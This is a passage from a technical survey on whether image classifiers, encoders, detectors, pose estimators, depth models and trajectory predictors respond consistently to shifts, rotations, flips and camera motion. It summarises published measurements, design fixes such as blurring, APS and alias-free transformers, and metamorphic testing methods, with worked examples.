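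Position codes cause a separate problem. Attention alone ignores the order of the tokens, so the model adds a learned list of numbers to each token to mark its place in the picture. A shift of exactly 16 pixels moves each patch intact to the next place, where it receives a different code. Some transformers use relative codes, which depend only on the distance between two patches. These solve the problem for shifts by whole patches, but smaller shifts still change the patches' contents.

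Some transformers use additional fixed grids. Swin, for example, restricts attention to windows of neighbouring tokens and later merges groups of tokens. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, show that both steps give different results when the tokens shift by less than a full window or group.

Neither convolutional networks nor transformers guarantee the correct response to a rotation. A convolutional filter that detects vertical edges responds differently once a rotation makes those edges horizontal. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) explains that position codes also make exact rotation equivariance difficult to achieve in transformers.

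A network can still learn to tolerate these changes from its training pictures, so only measurements can show how often its label changes.

### The first measurements, 2017 to 2019

Azulay and Weiss tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures each, three from Keras (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2) and three from PyTorch (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121). They moved a crop, moved a shrunken picture on a background that was either black or filled with a blend of nearby pixels, and enlarged the shrunken picture by one pixel without moving it. In some combinations of network and method, the one-pixel change altered the label for almost 30% of the pictures.

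That figure comes from unusual test pictures. The Keras version of ResNet50 changed its label for 29% of pictures on a black background but 14% when the crop was moved. The PyTorch version of the same network changed its label less often in both tests, so details of training or implementation also matter.

Further tests showed why the shrunken pictures were harder. A one-pixel change altered about 10% of labels when the pictures filled almost the whole input, but about 30% for the more modern networks when the pictures were only about 100 pixels wide. Azulay and Weiss then used ordinary crops and measured how closely each resembled its ten most similar training pictures. The networks almost never changed their label for the most typical pictures, but changed up to about 30% of labels for the least typical.

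They attribute this to the way people take photographs. Almost all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are close-ups with the face in the centre, so a network can learn to tolerate small shifts of these close-ups without learning to tolerate shifts of a small dog in the corner. A violation rate measured on well-framed photographs may therefore underestimate the rate on images from a security camera or a drone.

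The first results on rotation, from Engstrom and colleagues and from Pei and colleagues, date from 2017. Both studies rotated flat pictures.

Rotating an object in three dimensions is a harder test, because it reveals different sides of the object. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered three-dimensional models of familiar objects in many poses. The classifier Inception-v3 mislabelled 97% of all possible poses of objects that it recognised in their usual poses, and small changes of pose were often enough to cause an error. The 97% gives equal weight to poses that rarely occur, such as a bus on its roof, so it is not an error rate for ordinary photographs. Inception-v3 and the other networks discussed here are also now old.

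### DINOv2 and OpenCLIP

Many later systems use a large pretrained network, called an encoder, that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its contents. Other programs can use these numbers to classify pictures or search for similar ones. In 2024, Shifman and Weiss tested the encoders OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion pairs of pictures and texts, and DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabeled pictures. Developers had hoped that so much data would make networks robust to small shifts.

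A representation nearly always changes slightly when the picture shifts, so Shifman and Weiss needed a rule for which changes to count:

1. They computed the representation of a test picture.
2. They searched about 1,300 other pictures of the same class for the one with the most similar representation.
3. They shifted the test picture by one pixel and repeated the search.
4. If the search returned a different picture, they counted the representation as changed.

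They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and also recorded label changes. The table gives the share of pictures with a change. "Worst" means that at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts caused a change, and "random" means that a single randomly chosen shift did.

| Model | Nearest picture, worst | Nearest picture, random | Label, worst | Label, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 53.7% | 24.0% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
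| ConvNeXt-L | 34.4% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 43.0% | 18.0% | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| DINOv2 | 37.6% | 15.2% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Alias-free convnet | 10.2% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |

The paper's headline figure, about 40% for OpenCLIP and DINOv2, is how often the worst-case shift changed the nearest picture. Random shifts changed it less than half as often, and they changed only 2.4% of DINOv2's labels.

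The nearest-picture test is strict because a tiny change in the representation can reverse the order of two pictures that are almost equally similar to the test picture. All 1,300 pictures belong to the same class, so the nearest one can change without affecting the label. This matters for an image search, where users would see a different first result, but it is weak evidence of classification errors.

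The last row shows the network from the 2023 paper *Alias-Free Convnets*, whose design protects it against cyclic shifts. The worst realistic one-pixel shift still changed the nearest picture in about 10% of cases (11% in the abstract).

Larger shifts caused more changes. Under the worst shift of up to nine pixels, DINOv2's nearest picture changed in 73% of cases and its label in 16%.

### Why accuracy can stay the same while labels change

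Some studies reach the opposite conclusion about vision transformers. In *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) compared two transformers with four convolutional networks on pictures of cars and dogs. They shifted the crop by up to 16 pixels in both directions, much as Shifman and Weiss did later. Accuracy fell only slightly for all six models, and Kim, Choi and colleagues concluded that trained transformers are sufficiently shift-invariant.

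The two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured average accuracy, which, as explained earlier, does not determine how many labels change. Let

- h be the share of pictures whose correct label becomes wrong,
- r the share whose wrong label becomes correct, and
- w the share whose wrong label becomes a different wrong label.

Then, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*,

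loss of accuracy = h − r
share of changed labels = h + r + w.

Suppose that shifting 1,000 pictures changes 80 of a classifier's labels: 30 from correct to wrong, 30 from wrong to correct, and 20 from one wrong label to another. Accuracy is unchanged, but consistency is 92% because only 920 labels stayed the same.

The models that Kim and colleagues tested could therefore have changed labels often despite their small loss of accuracy, although that loss does not prove that they did. Accuracy is the right measure if a user only needs the same number of correct answers in a large batch of unrelated pictures. Consistency matters more for a camera that watches one object over time, because the object's label may change from one frame to the next.

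*Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2022) measured the accuracy and consistency of networks that differed only in the step that combines information from different positions. When the pictures were shifted by up to 64 pixels, networks with convolutions kept their labels most often, and the one that used attention across the whole picture kept them least often. At three of the four model sizes, accuracy on unshifted pictures would not have revealed this difference in consistency, because the attention network and a network with ordinary convolutions scored within 0.3 percentage points of each other.

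When Hu and colleagues rotated the pictures by up to 45°, a network with flexible convolutions, whose sampling positions depend on the picture, was the most consistent. This consistency came from training, since the network's design does not guarantee the same answer after a rotation.

### Blurring before subsampling

Engineers have long known that a signal needs blurring before its resolution is reduced. Richard Zhang (2019) applied this rule to networks in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*. His method divides max pooling into a step that takes the maximum at every position and a step that blurs the result and then keeps every other value. For the row from the earlier example, the calculation is:

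| Step | Source row | Row shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of each value and its right neighbour | 0, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ | 1.25, 3.75, 5, 3.75, 1.25, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1.25, 3.75, 5, 3.75, 1.25, 0, 0 |
| Every other value | 1.25, 5, 1.25, 0 | 0, 3.75, 3.75, 0 |
| Average | 1.875 | 1.875 |

The remaining values differ, but their averages are now equal. The next layer can make the averages differ again. Suppose it subtracts 4 from each value and replaces negative results with 0, a typical operation in these networks. The source row then becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, while the shifted row becomes 0, 0, 0, 0.

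Azulay and Weiss used a similar example to explain why blurring helped only partly in their tests. For small pictures on a larger background, networks that used Zhang's method still changed their label after about 15% of one-pixel shifts. For the least typical pictures, the rate reached 20%.

Adding more transformed pictures to the training data also had limited success. When Azulay and Weiss tried this with ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the network became more consistent mainly on pictures produced in the same way as the added ones. A tester who uses the developers' augmentation procedure may therefore overestimate how well the network handles other shifts.

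### Choosing the grid from the picture

Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), which Chaman and Dokmanić introduced in *Truly Shift-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, compares the possible grids of positions and keeps the one whose values have the largest sum of squares. The positions it keeps can therefore change from one input to another.

In the first step of the example above, the source row is 0, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0. The first, third, fifth and seventh values are 0, 5, 0, 0, and the others are 5, 5, 0, 0. APS keeps 5, 5, 0, 0. In the shifted row, the same two sets of positions hold 0, 5, 5, 0 and 0, 5, 0, 0, and APS keeps 0, 5, 5, 0. This is the earlier result moved one place to the right, so the average stays the same.

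Rojas-Gomez and colleagues apply the idea to transformers. Their model scores the tokens from every possible position of the patch grid and uses the position with the highest score. It chooses attention windows and merges tokens in a similar way, and its position codes measure distance as if opposite edges of the image touched. These models give an image the same label after any whole-pixel cyclic shift. In figures collected by Shifman and Weiss, two of them reach 77.5% and 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with consistency of 100% and 99.98% respectively.

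The guarantee does not cover realistic shifts, because a new column of pixels can change which grid is selected. It also does not cover half-pixel shifts, which change the pixel values themselves.

### Selecting a crop

Shifman and Weiss leave the network unchanged and try to feed it the same part of the scene after every shift. Their method scores every possible 140-by-140-pixel crop of a picture 224 pixels wide and gives the network only the crop with the highest score. The scoring formula doesn't have to locate the object. Even random weights work, because the same crop always receives the same score.

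After a one-pixel shift, most crops are still available, so the same one usually wins. The choice can change only if the winning crop lies near the edge of the picture, or if a newly available crop has a higher score. For a picture n pixels wide, crops k pixels wide and shifts of up to d pixels, the probability that every shift leads to the same crop is at least

((n − k + 1 − 2d) / (n − k + 1 + 2d))²,

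provided that the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere. With n = 224, k = 140 and d = 1, this gives (83/87)², or 91%. The network may also give the same output for two different crops, so the measured results can be better than this.

With DINOv2, crop selection reduced the worst-case rate of nearest-picture changes from 37.6% to about 5% and of label changes from 6.6% to 1.3% or less. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4–82.7%. The method needs no retraining, but smaller crops leave out part of the scene. The accuracy loss also varies between models, with ConvNeXt-L losing about five percentage points. The guarantee weakens for larger shifts, to 42% at nine pixels, and does not cover shifts by fractions of a pixel.

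### Alias-Free ViT

Michaeli and Soudry redesigned a transformer so that it would also tolerate shifts by fractions of a pixel. They started from XCiT, an existing model, and made several changes:

- A series of smaller reductions replaces the single jump from pixels to patches, and each reduction first removes detail that is too fine for the new grid.
- Operations that create new fine detail, such as replacing negative values, run at a higher resolution, and a filter then removes the excess detail.
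- The model has no position codes.

They kept XCiT's form of attention, which compares channels (the separate numbers within each token) instead of positions. Each comparison is a sum over the whole picture, so it stays the same when the whole picture shifts. In ordinary attention, a shift of less than one patch can change how strongly each patch affects the others.

The following results are for ImageNet with cyclic shifts, and the consistency figures use random shifts. Worst-case accuracy counts a picture as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly at all 169 shifts on a grid. The whole-pixel grid extends six pixels in each direction, and the half-pixel grid extends three pixels.

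| Model | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst-case accuracy, whole pixels | Worst-case accuracy, half pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| XCiT-Nano with APS | 68.4% | 100.0% | 87.5% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
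| XCiT-Small with APS | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

With the worst whole-pixel shift for each picture, the ordinary XCiT-Small model loses 11 percentage points of accuracy, while the alias-free version loses half a point. APS handles whole-pixel shifts perfectly, as its design guarantees, but the alias-free model is clearly better on half-pixel shifts.

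Michaeli and Soudry also tested realistic shifts, made by moving a crop, and fractional shifts, made by sixths of a pixel with bilinear interpolation. The alias-free model had the highest worst-case accuracy in both tests, ahead of ordinary XCiT, the APS version, Swin, CvT and ViT-Base. ViT-Base, the original vision transformer design, lost the most accuracy when the crop moved, but under fractional shifts it did better than ordinary XCiT, Swin and CvT. So a model's ranking in one kind of shift test may not hold in another.

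The main disadvantage is slower training. The alias-free XCiT-Small took 487 hours to train on eight graphics cards, compared with 69 hours for the ordinary model and 98 for the APS version. Most of the extra time is spent changing the resolution without losing or adding detail.

### Results from 2026

*What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2 on segmentation. It transformed each picture, computed the encoder's features, moved them back to their original positions and passed them to a simple classifier. The score is the IoU between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes.

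| Transformation | DINOv2 | Version without position codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.762 | 0.757 |
| Cyclic shift | 0.760 | 0.757 |
| Upside-down flip | 0.476 | 0.482 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.456 | 0.436 |

The cyclic shift had almost no effect, but a quarter turn lowered the score by about 40%. Removing the position codes did not prevent the drop, so they cannot be the main cause. A more likely cause is that few training photographs show the sky at the side. A quarter turn is far larger than the tilt of a hand-held camera. The average score also does not show how many individual pixels changed class.

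Researchers also continue to change the architecture. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* reports that networks that average their responses over the whole picture lost 5 percentage points of accuracy on shifted ImageNet pictures, while the baseline lost 9. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) builds equivariance to rotations and reflections into a transformer.

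*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that when pictures were shifted, or padded and cropped, at least one altered version changed the answer of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, for about 16–17% of the pictures.

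## Do detectors, pose estimators and depth models move their outputs correctly?

The outputs of detectors, pose estimators and depth models move only approximately as they should under many geometric changes. In tests from 2025 and 2026, detectors lost more objects when the objects turned than when they moved, and depth models made their largest average errors when the camera rolled.

A box, a wrist position or a depth can be wrong by different amounts, whereas a class label is either the same or different. The tester therefore has to match the corresponding parts of the two outputs and then measure the size of each error.

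### Matching boxes in two pictures

A detector returns a list of boxes, and the list for the follow-up input may differ in order and length from the list for the source input. After a shift of ten pixels to the right, a tester can match the two lists as follows:

1. Add ten pixels to the left and right edges of each source box to get the expected boxes. Leave out objects that have moved out of the frame.
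2. Calculate the IoU of every expected box with every box that the detector returned for the shifted picture.
3. Pair the two boxes with the highest IoU, then the best remaining two, and stop when no remaining pair has an IoU of at least 0.1.
4. Check whether the boxes in each pair have the same class and an IoU of at least 0.5.

The example gives the left and right edges of each box in pixels. Paired boxes have the same top and bottom edges.

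| Expected box | Returned box | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, 130–270 | Dog, 130–270 | 1.00 | Pass |
| Cat, 310–390 | Dog, 312–392 | 0.95 | Relabelled |
| Ball, 430–460 | Ball, 445–475 | 0.33 | Misplaced |
| Person, 30–90 | None | None | Missed |
| None | Chair, 500–560 | None | Added |

If the tester raised the limit in step 3 from 0.1 to 0.5, the two ball boxes would stay unpaired, and the test would report a missed ball and an added ball instead of a misplaced one. Similarly, if the test paired only boxes of the same class, it would report the relabelled cat as a missed cat and an added dog.

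"Missed" and "added" describe only the difference between the two outputs. If an "added" chair is in both pictures, the detector failed to detect it in the source picture, and the follow-up output is the better one.

Many earlier relations checked only whether an object was still detected. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes one that requires an object detected in one video frame to be detected again in a later frame. *SETA* (2026) combines checks on class, overlap and confidence into a composite relation, which a detector satisfies only if all three are acceptable. This gives a clear pass or fail, but the tester has to record the individual checks to know which ones failed.

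Another option is to compare average precision over a whole collection. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for traffic lights in *TigAug*. They cut a light out of a photograph and moved it sideways by the width of its box, turned it between upright and horizontal, or rescaled it. The expected box changes in the same way, and the red lamp has to be at the top of an upright light or the left of a horizontal one. Over these and nine other changes, including rain and overexposure, average precision fell by 39.8% for four detectors. The figure does not separate the geometric changes from the others, or missed lights from misplaced ones.

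### Rotated objects disappear

*ContextShift* (2026) rotated, shrank, enlarged or moved objects in labelled pictures and tested five detectors on each type of change separately. A higher robustness score in the table means the detector performed better under that change.

| Change to the object | Robustness score | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.57 | 30.2% fewer detections per picture |
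| Shrinking | 0.81 | 106.2% more missed objects per picture |
| Movement | 0.94 | 9.3% fewer detections per picture |

False detections hardly increased, so the detectors mostly failed by missing objects. A tester who calculates IoU only for paired boxes would overlook these failures, because a missed object has no second box. Testers therefore need to report the number of unpaired boxes alongside the average IoU.

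A rotated object in an upright scene is also unusual, so these results don't show how the detectors would respond to a tilted camera, which turns the background too.

*Fully Rotation-Equivariant Spectral-Spatial Learning for Multispectral Object Detection* (2026) describes a detector designed so that, under stated conditions, its raw outputs follow quarter turns of the image exactly, apart from rounding errors. This guarantee does not cover the final steps, which convert the raw outputs into boxes and remove duplicates. Nor does it cover other angles, so the paper tests those separately by rotating each image through a full circle in 1° steps, enlarging the canvas each time so that no object leaves the frame.

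### Confidence and location in a laptop-repair robot

A detector can still find every object but become less certain or less accurate. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in a robot that the Danish Technological Institute is developing to replace laptop screens. The robot must find screws before removing them, and a wrong detection can lead it to damage the laptop.

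The tool PROBE adds a soft-edged patch of colour near a screw and searches for small, weak patches that disturb the detector. This change to the picture is not geometric. The screw does not move, so its box must not move either, which makes the test an invariance relation on position.

Isaku and colleagues tested three YOLOv11 detectors: origSCDM, trained only on black screws; noscrewSCDM, whose training data also included objects that are not screws; and fixtureSCDM, whose training data also included screw fixtures. They compared each output with labelled boxes and counted four kinds of failure: missed objects, misplaced objects, relabelled objects, and ambiguous cases with conflicting predictions for one object.

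PROBE's patches caused a failure in 26.3% of cases for the detector origSCDM, 23.3% for noscrewSCDM and 10.4% for fixtureSCDM, compared with 9.9%, 6.4% and 1.5% for random patches. The most common kind of failure also differed between detectors. Each search produced 40 patches per picture. For origSCDM, these caused an average of about 7.2 relabelled objects per picture, while missed and misplaced objects each averaged less than one. For fixtureSCDM, misplaced boxes were the most common failure, at about 2.7 per picture.

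For the patches that caused no failure, Isaku and colleagues measured how far the output had changed:

confidence deviation = |confidence before − confidence after|
location deviation = |IoU before − IoU after|,

where each IoU compares the detector's box with the labelled box. They sorted the deviations into four levels and counted moderate and large ones as violations.

| Deviation | origSCDM | noscrewSCDM | fixtureSCDM |
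|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence: minor, up to 0.01 | 34.9% | 42.7% | 91.0% |
| Confidence: small, up to 0.05 | 47.4% | 47.5% | 8.1% |
| Confidence: moderate, up to 0.10 | 10.5% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Confidence: large, above 0.10 | 7.3% | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| Location: minor, up to 0.01 | 29.6% | 25.0% | 77.2% |
| Location: small, up to 0.05 | 59.9% | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| Location: moderate, up to 0.10 | 10.4% | 14.9% | 0.02% |
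| Location: large, above 0.10 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

The two measures rank the weaker detectors differently. origSCDM had more confidence violations than noscrewSCDM (17.8% against 9.8%) but fewer location violations (10.5% against 17.5%). A tester who checked only confidence would choose noscrewSCDM, even though its boxes are less stable and a robot relies on the box to place a screwdriver.

fixtureSCDM was the most stable on both measures. Its training pictures included rotated and cropped copies, but the training sets differed in other ways too, and its evaluation used only 71 pictures. The study therefore cannot show that rotation and cropping made it stable. All these rates also come from patches that the search had selected, and from pictures in the detectors' own training data, so they do not predict how often the robot will fail at work.

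The location measure can miss a shift in the detector's box. Suppose a screw's labelled box is 50 pixels wide and high, and the detector's box is 5 pixels too far left before the change and 5 pixels too far right afterwards. Both detected boxes have an IoU of 0.82 with the label, so the deviation is zero even though the box has moved 10 pixels relative to the label. Comparing the two detected boxes directly gives an IoU of 0.67, which reveals the shift, and requires no labels.

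### Body landmarks

A pose estimator names its keypoints, so nobody has to match a left wrist with a left wrist. The tester instead has to combine dozens of position errors into one result. Duran, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems*, built a tool for this called MET-POSE. It has three geometric rules:

- **Rotation.** The picture turns by 5°, 10°, 15° or 25° about its centre, and every keypoint must turn with it.
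- **Mirroring.** The picture flips left to right, upside down or both, and every keypoint must flip too.
- **Stretching.** The height and width change by separate factors between 0.6 and 1.4. Each keypoint must keep its relative position, so a wrist halfway across the source picture must be halfway across the stretched one.

An identity rule checks that the estimator gives the same output when it is run twice on the same picture. Other rules change the resolution, brightness, colours or sharpness, and the keypoints must stay where they were. Duran and colleagues used 122 settings, 19 of them geometric.

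For each pair of pictures, MET-POSE calculates the distance between each expected keypoint and the one the estimator returned. It divides body distances by the distance between the shoulders, face distances by the distance between the irises, and hand distances by the distance from the wrist to the first joint of the middle finger. The error for the picture is the median of these values. If the estimator detects a person in only one of the two pictures, the error is infinite. If it detects nobody in either picture, the error is zero, even though every test picture contained a person.

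The median error across 33 body keypoints is the 17th smallest, so 16 keypoints could be anywhere without causing a violation. Duran and colleagues chose the median because many applications still work when one keypoint is badly wrong. A tester who cares about a particular joint has to measure that joint separately.

They tested MediaPipe Holistic, a widely used pose estimator, on 835 film frames from the FLIC collection and 55,775 frames of sign language from PHOENIX. They weren't testing for a particular application, so they tried thresholds from 0.01 upwards. Their counts for the body keypoints give the following shares of pictures with a violation in at least one of the 122 settings.

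| Error threshold | FLIC | PHOENIX |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 shoulder widths | 99.8% | 100% |
| 0.7 shoulder widths | 98.9% | 78.5% |
| 1.0 shoulder widths | 93.3% | 68.1% |
| Infinite (person found in only one picture) | 83.5% | 66.3% |

The high rates partly reflect the number of settings tried on each picture. If each of 122 settings failed independently on 1% of pictures, 71% of pictures would fail at least once. Duran and colleagues also warn that some settings do not suit these pictures and make the error rates artificially high. They therefore repeated the tests with a smaller set of rules, and with only greyscale and left-right mirroring.

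With those two rules, body keypoints showed very few errors at higher thresholds, but hand keypoints on PHOENIX showed many more. Hand errors matter for sign language, but the hand measure is also stricter. If the shoulders are 200 pixels apart and the wrist is 50 pixels from the finger joint, a threshold of 0.2 allows an error of 40 pixels for the body and only 10 for the hand.

For the mirror rule, Duran and colleagues describe only how the positions must flip, but the left and right names must also be swapped, as explained earlier. If their program omits this step, even a perfect estimator appears to misplace both shoulders by a full shoulder width. The PHOENIX counts would fit such an omission. At a threshold of 0.3, every picture violated the rules under at least two settings, while at 0.7, 11,996 pictures had no violations. If the names were not swapped, the left-right and upside-down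 flips would both fail on every picture. However, upside-down people are also hard to recognise, so the counts do not establish the cause.

FLIC has hand-labelled keypoints, so Duran and colleagues could compare MET-POSE with ordinary testing. In ordinary testing, a picture failed if the output for the unmodified picture was further from the labels than the threshold. At low thresholds, nearly every picture failed both tests. At higher thresholds, MET-POSE with either the full or the smaller rule set found many more failing pictures than ordinary testing. The two sets of failing pictures overlapped, but each method also found failures that the other missed.

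This comparison favours MET-POSE, because a picture can fail the labelled test only once but can fail MET-POSE up to 122 times. The partial overlap is more informative, because it shows that each test catches errors the other misses. MET-POSE misses an error that is the same in the original and transformed pictures, while the labelled test misses one that appears only after the transformation.

### Depth under a moving camera

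A depth map can be wrong in both position and value. Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, tested nine models on computer-generated scenes. A program built 38 scenes, each around a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus, and rendered 13,693 versions with exact depths. Because the program rendered each version from scratch, the images have no black borders or interpolation blur.

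There were three kinds of camera change:

- In a **roll**, the camera turns about its optical axis, which rotates the picture.
- In a **pan or tilt**, it turns left, right, up or down without changing position.
- In a **dolly zoom**, it moves backwards or forwards while the lens zooms to keep the main object about the same size in the picture.

The dolly zoom tests whether a model can use perspective. Suppose a desk's front and back edges are each 1 metre wide, the front edge is 2 metres from the camera, the back edge is 3 metres away, and the focal length is 1,000 pixels. The edges are then 500 and 333 pixels wide in the image. If the camera moves back 2 metres and the focal length doubles, the front edge stays 500 pixels wide but the back edge grows to 400, so the desk looks flatter even though its shape hasn't changed.

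Nugent and colleagues calculated three scores from Δ, the average difference between two depth maps as a share of the reference depth. Let x₀ be the model's output for the original scene, xᵢ its output for version i, and yᵢ the true depth map for that version.

- Average error is the mean of Δ(xᵢ, yᵢ) over all versions, including the original.
- Instability is the variance of Δ(xᵢ, yᵢ) over the same versions.
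- Self-inconsistency is the mean of Δ(xᵢ, x₀)² over the changed versions.

Only self-inconsistency compares two outputs, as a metamorphic test does, so it can reveal changes that don't show up in the other scores. Suppose a model places the left end of a desk 5% too far away and, after a roll, places the right end 5% too far away instead. The error is the same size both times, so the model looks stable, but its two depth maps disagree about the desk's shape.

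Calculating self-inconsistency requires a known relation between the two depth maps. Nugent and colleagues calculated it for the roll, after accounting for the rotation, but not for the pan, tilt or dolly zoom, which change the true depths. A tester could still calculate it for a pure camera turn, using the earlier formula for Z′. Nugent and colleagues also left out four relative-depth models because they saw no clear way to fit the scale and constant without the true depths.

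The table shows the other five models. Lower scores are better, and the scores refer to the main object in each scene.

| Model | Roll: error | Roll: instability | Roll: self-inconsistency | Pan/tilt: error | Pan/tilt: instability | Dolly zoom: error | Dolly zoom: instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 2.62 | 0.41 | 3.78 | 2.42 | 0.45 | 2.74 | 0.79 |
| UniDepthV2 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 1.84 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.47 | 0.44 |
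| Metric3D V2 | 1.81 | 0.37 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 0.32 | 1.84 | 0.48 |
| Depth Pro | 1.70 | 0.50 | 2.12 | 1.11 | 0.30 | 1.18 | 0.35 |
| MoGe | 1.85 | 0.34 | 2.04 | 1.34 | 0.28 | 1.48 | 0.44 |

Averaged over all nine models, the roll caused the largest error (2.06) of the 11 kinds of change in the main results, and the dolly zoom caused the greatest instability (0.55). Pan and tilt caused an error of 1.72 and an instability of 0.35. Lighting changes caused the same error but an instability of only 0.18. For the five models in the table, the roll also caused the highest self-inconsistency, averaging 2.42, compared with 1.12 to 2.04 for changes of material, lighting and object size.

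Depth Pro had the smallest error under all three camera changes but was the least stable of the nine models under the roll. In one scene, it placed the middle of a fish closest to the camera when the head was closest. A model can therefore be accurate on ordinary upright pictures and still respond unstably to a tilted camera.

On average, the errors were moderate. After a roll, about 75% of the object's pixels had a depth within 2.8% of the truth, compared with about 81% after a pan or tilt. These figures measure the object's shape more than its distance, because Nugent and colleagues first fitted each output to the true depths with a scale and a constant. When they fitted only a scale for the five models, the roll was still difficult and became less stable than the dolly zoom, at 1.64 against 1.17. A tester who wants to check metric depth has to compare the depths without a fit, because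 fitting a scale removes errors in overall distance.

The scenes contained no streets. Nugent and colleagues also tested one change at a time, but a hand-held camera usually rolls, turns and moves all at once.

### Objects in laser scans

Tests of LiDAR detectors use three-dimensional boxes. *LiRTest*, described in its abstract as the first automated tool for testing LiDAR-based vehicles, applied affine transformations and simulated weather to point clouds. *MetaLiDAR* (2024) changes individual objects instead. Its three kinds of relation are insertion, deletion and affine transformation of an object, according to *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024).

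Each kind implies a different change to the list of boxes:

| Change to the scan | Expected change to the output | Typical violation |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a car | One new box at its position; the other boxes stay | The new car has no box, or an old box disappears |
| Delete a car | Its box disappears; the other boxes stay | A box remains where the car was |
| Move, turn or rescale a car | Its box changes in the same way; the other boxes stay | The box has the wrong position, heading or size |

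These expectations assume that the edited scan has the right gaps and hidden surfaces, and that the inserted car does not hide one that was already there.

A three-dimensional box usually includes a heading, so it can turn exactly with the car, as a tilted box turns with a picture. The tester has to compare the heading as well as the overlap, because a box whose heading is wrong by 180° can fill the same space and have an IoU of 1 while the car appears to face the other way.

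### Predictions with many possible answers

Some models return several possible outputs, which may differ each time they run. Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues (2024) tested one such model, YNet, in *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing*. YNet predicts where pedestrians will walk. It takes a person's recent path and a map that divides the scene into types of ground, and returns 20 possible paths.

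Spieker and colleagues used two relations to test a program that predicts paths. When they mirrored the map and the recent path, the predicted paths had to be mirrored too. When they changed the factor used to shrink the scene from 0.25, the usual value, to 0.2 or 0.3, only the scale of the predicted paths could change. They changed the map instead of the photograph because mirroring a photograph would reverse any writing on the road.

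They could not compare individual paths, because two runs on the same input give different ones, so they used the Wasserstein distance. It pairs each path in one set with exactly one path in the other so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. For example, suppose one set of paths ends at 0 and 10 metres along a street and the other ends at 5 and 5 metres. Both sets average 5 metres, so comparing averages shows no difference, but the Wasserstein distance does, because each endpoint is 5 metres from its partner.

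The test works as follows:

1. YNet predicts paths for the source input eight times, which gives eight sets of 20 paths.
2. The program calculates the Wasserstein distance between every two sets. The mean μ and standard deviation s of these distances show how much the output varies by chance.
3. YNet predicts one set of paths for the follow-up input.
4. The program transforms the source paths as the relation requires and calculates their distance D from the follow-up paths.
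5. It calculates z = (D − μ)/s and counts a violation if a distance this unusual would occur by chance in at most 5% of cases.

If repeated predictions differ by 2.0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, a distance of 2.8 gives z = 2.7 and counts as a violation. Under ideal conditions, the test would still flag about 5% of comparisons for a model that satisfied the relation perfectly.

The scenes came from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which also records where the people went, so Spieker and colleagues could apply the same statistical test to two label-based errors, the average distance of all 20 predicted paths from the true path and the distance of the closest one. The table gives violation rates for short-term tests, in which YNet predicted the next 4.8 seconds, and long-term tests, in which it predicted the next 30 seconds.

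| Test | Wasserstein distance | Average of 20 paths | Closest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, vertical mirroring | 61.0% | 65.2% | 27.0% |
| Short-term, horizontal mirroring | 61.9% | 64.6% | 26.1% |
| Short-term, rescaling | 71.1% | 75.6% | 36.1% |
| Long-term, vertical mirroring | 33.6% | 37.7% | 42.7% |
| Long-term, horizontal mirroring | 33.6% | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| Long-term, rescaling | 44.1% | 48.0% | 40.8% |

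The Wasserstein test, which doesn't use labels, gave violation rates within about five percentage points of those for the average path error. Spieker and colleagues also found substantial agreement on which individual comparisons were violations. In the short-term tests, significant changes in the closest path were much less common. Mirroring therefore often altered the spread of the predictions without making the best one much worse. This still matters for a robot that has to avoid every likely path, because it needs the whole spread to be right.

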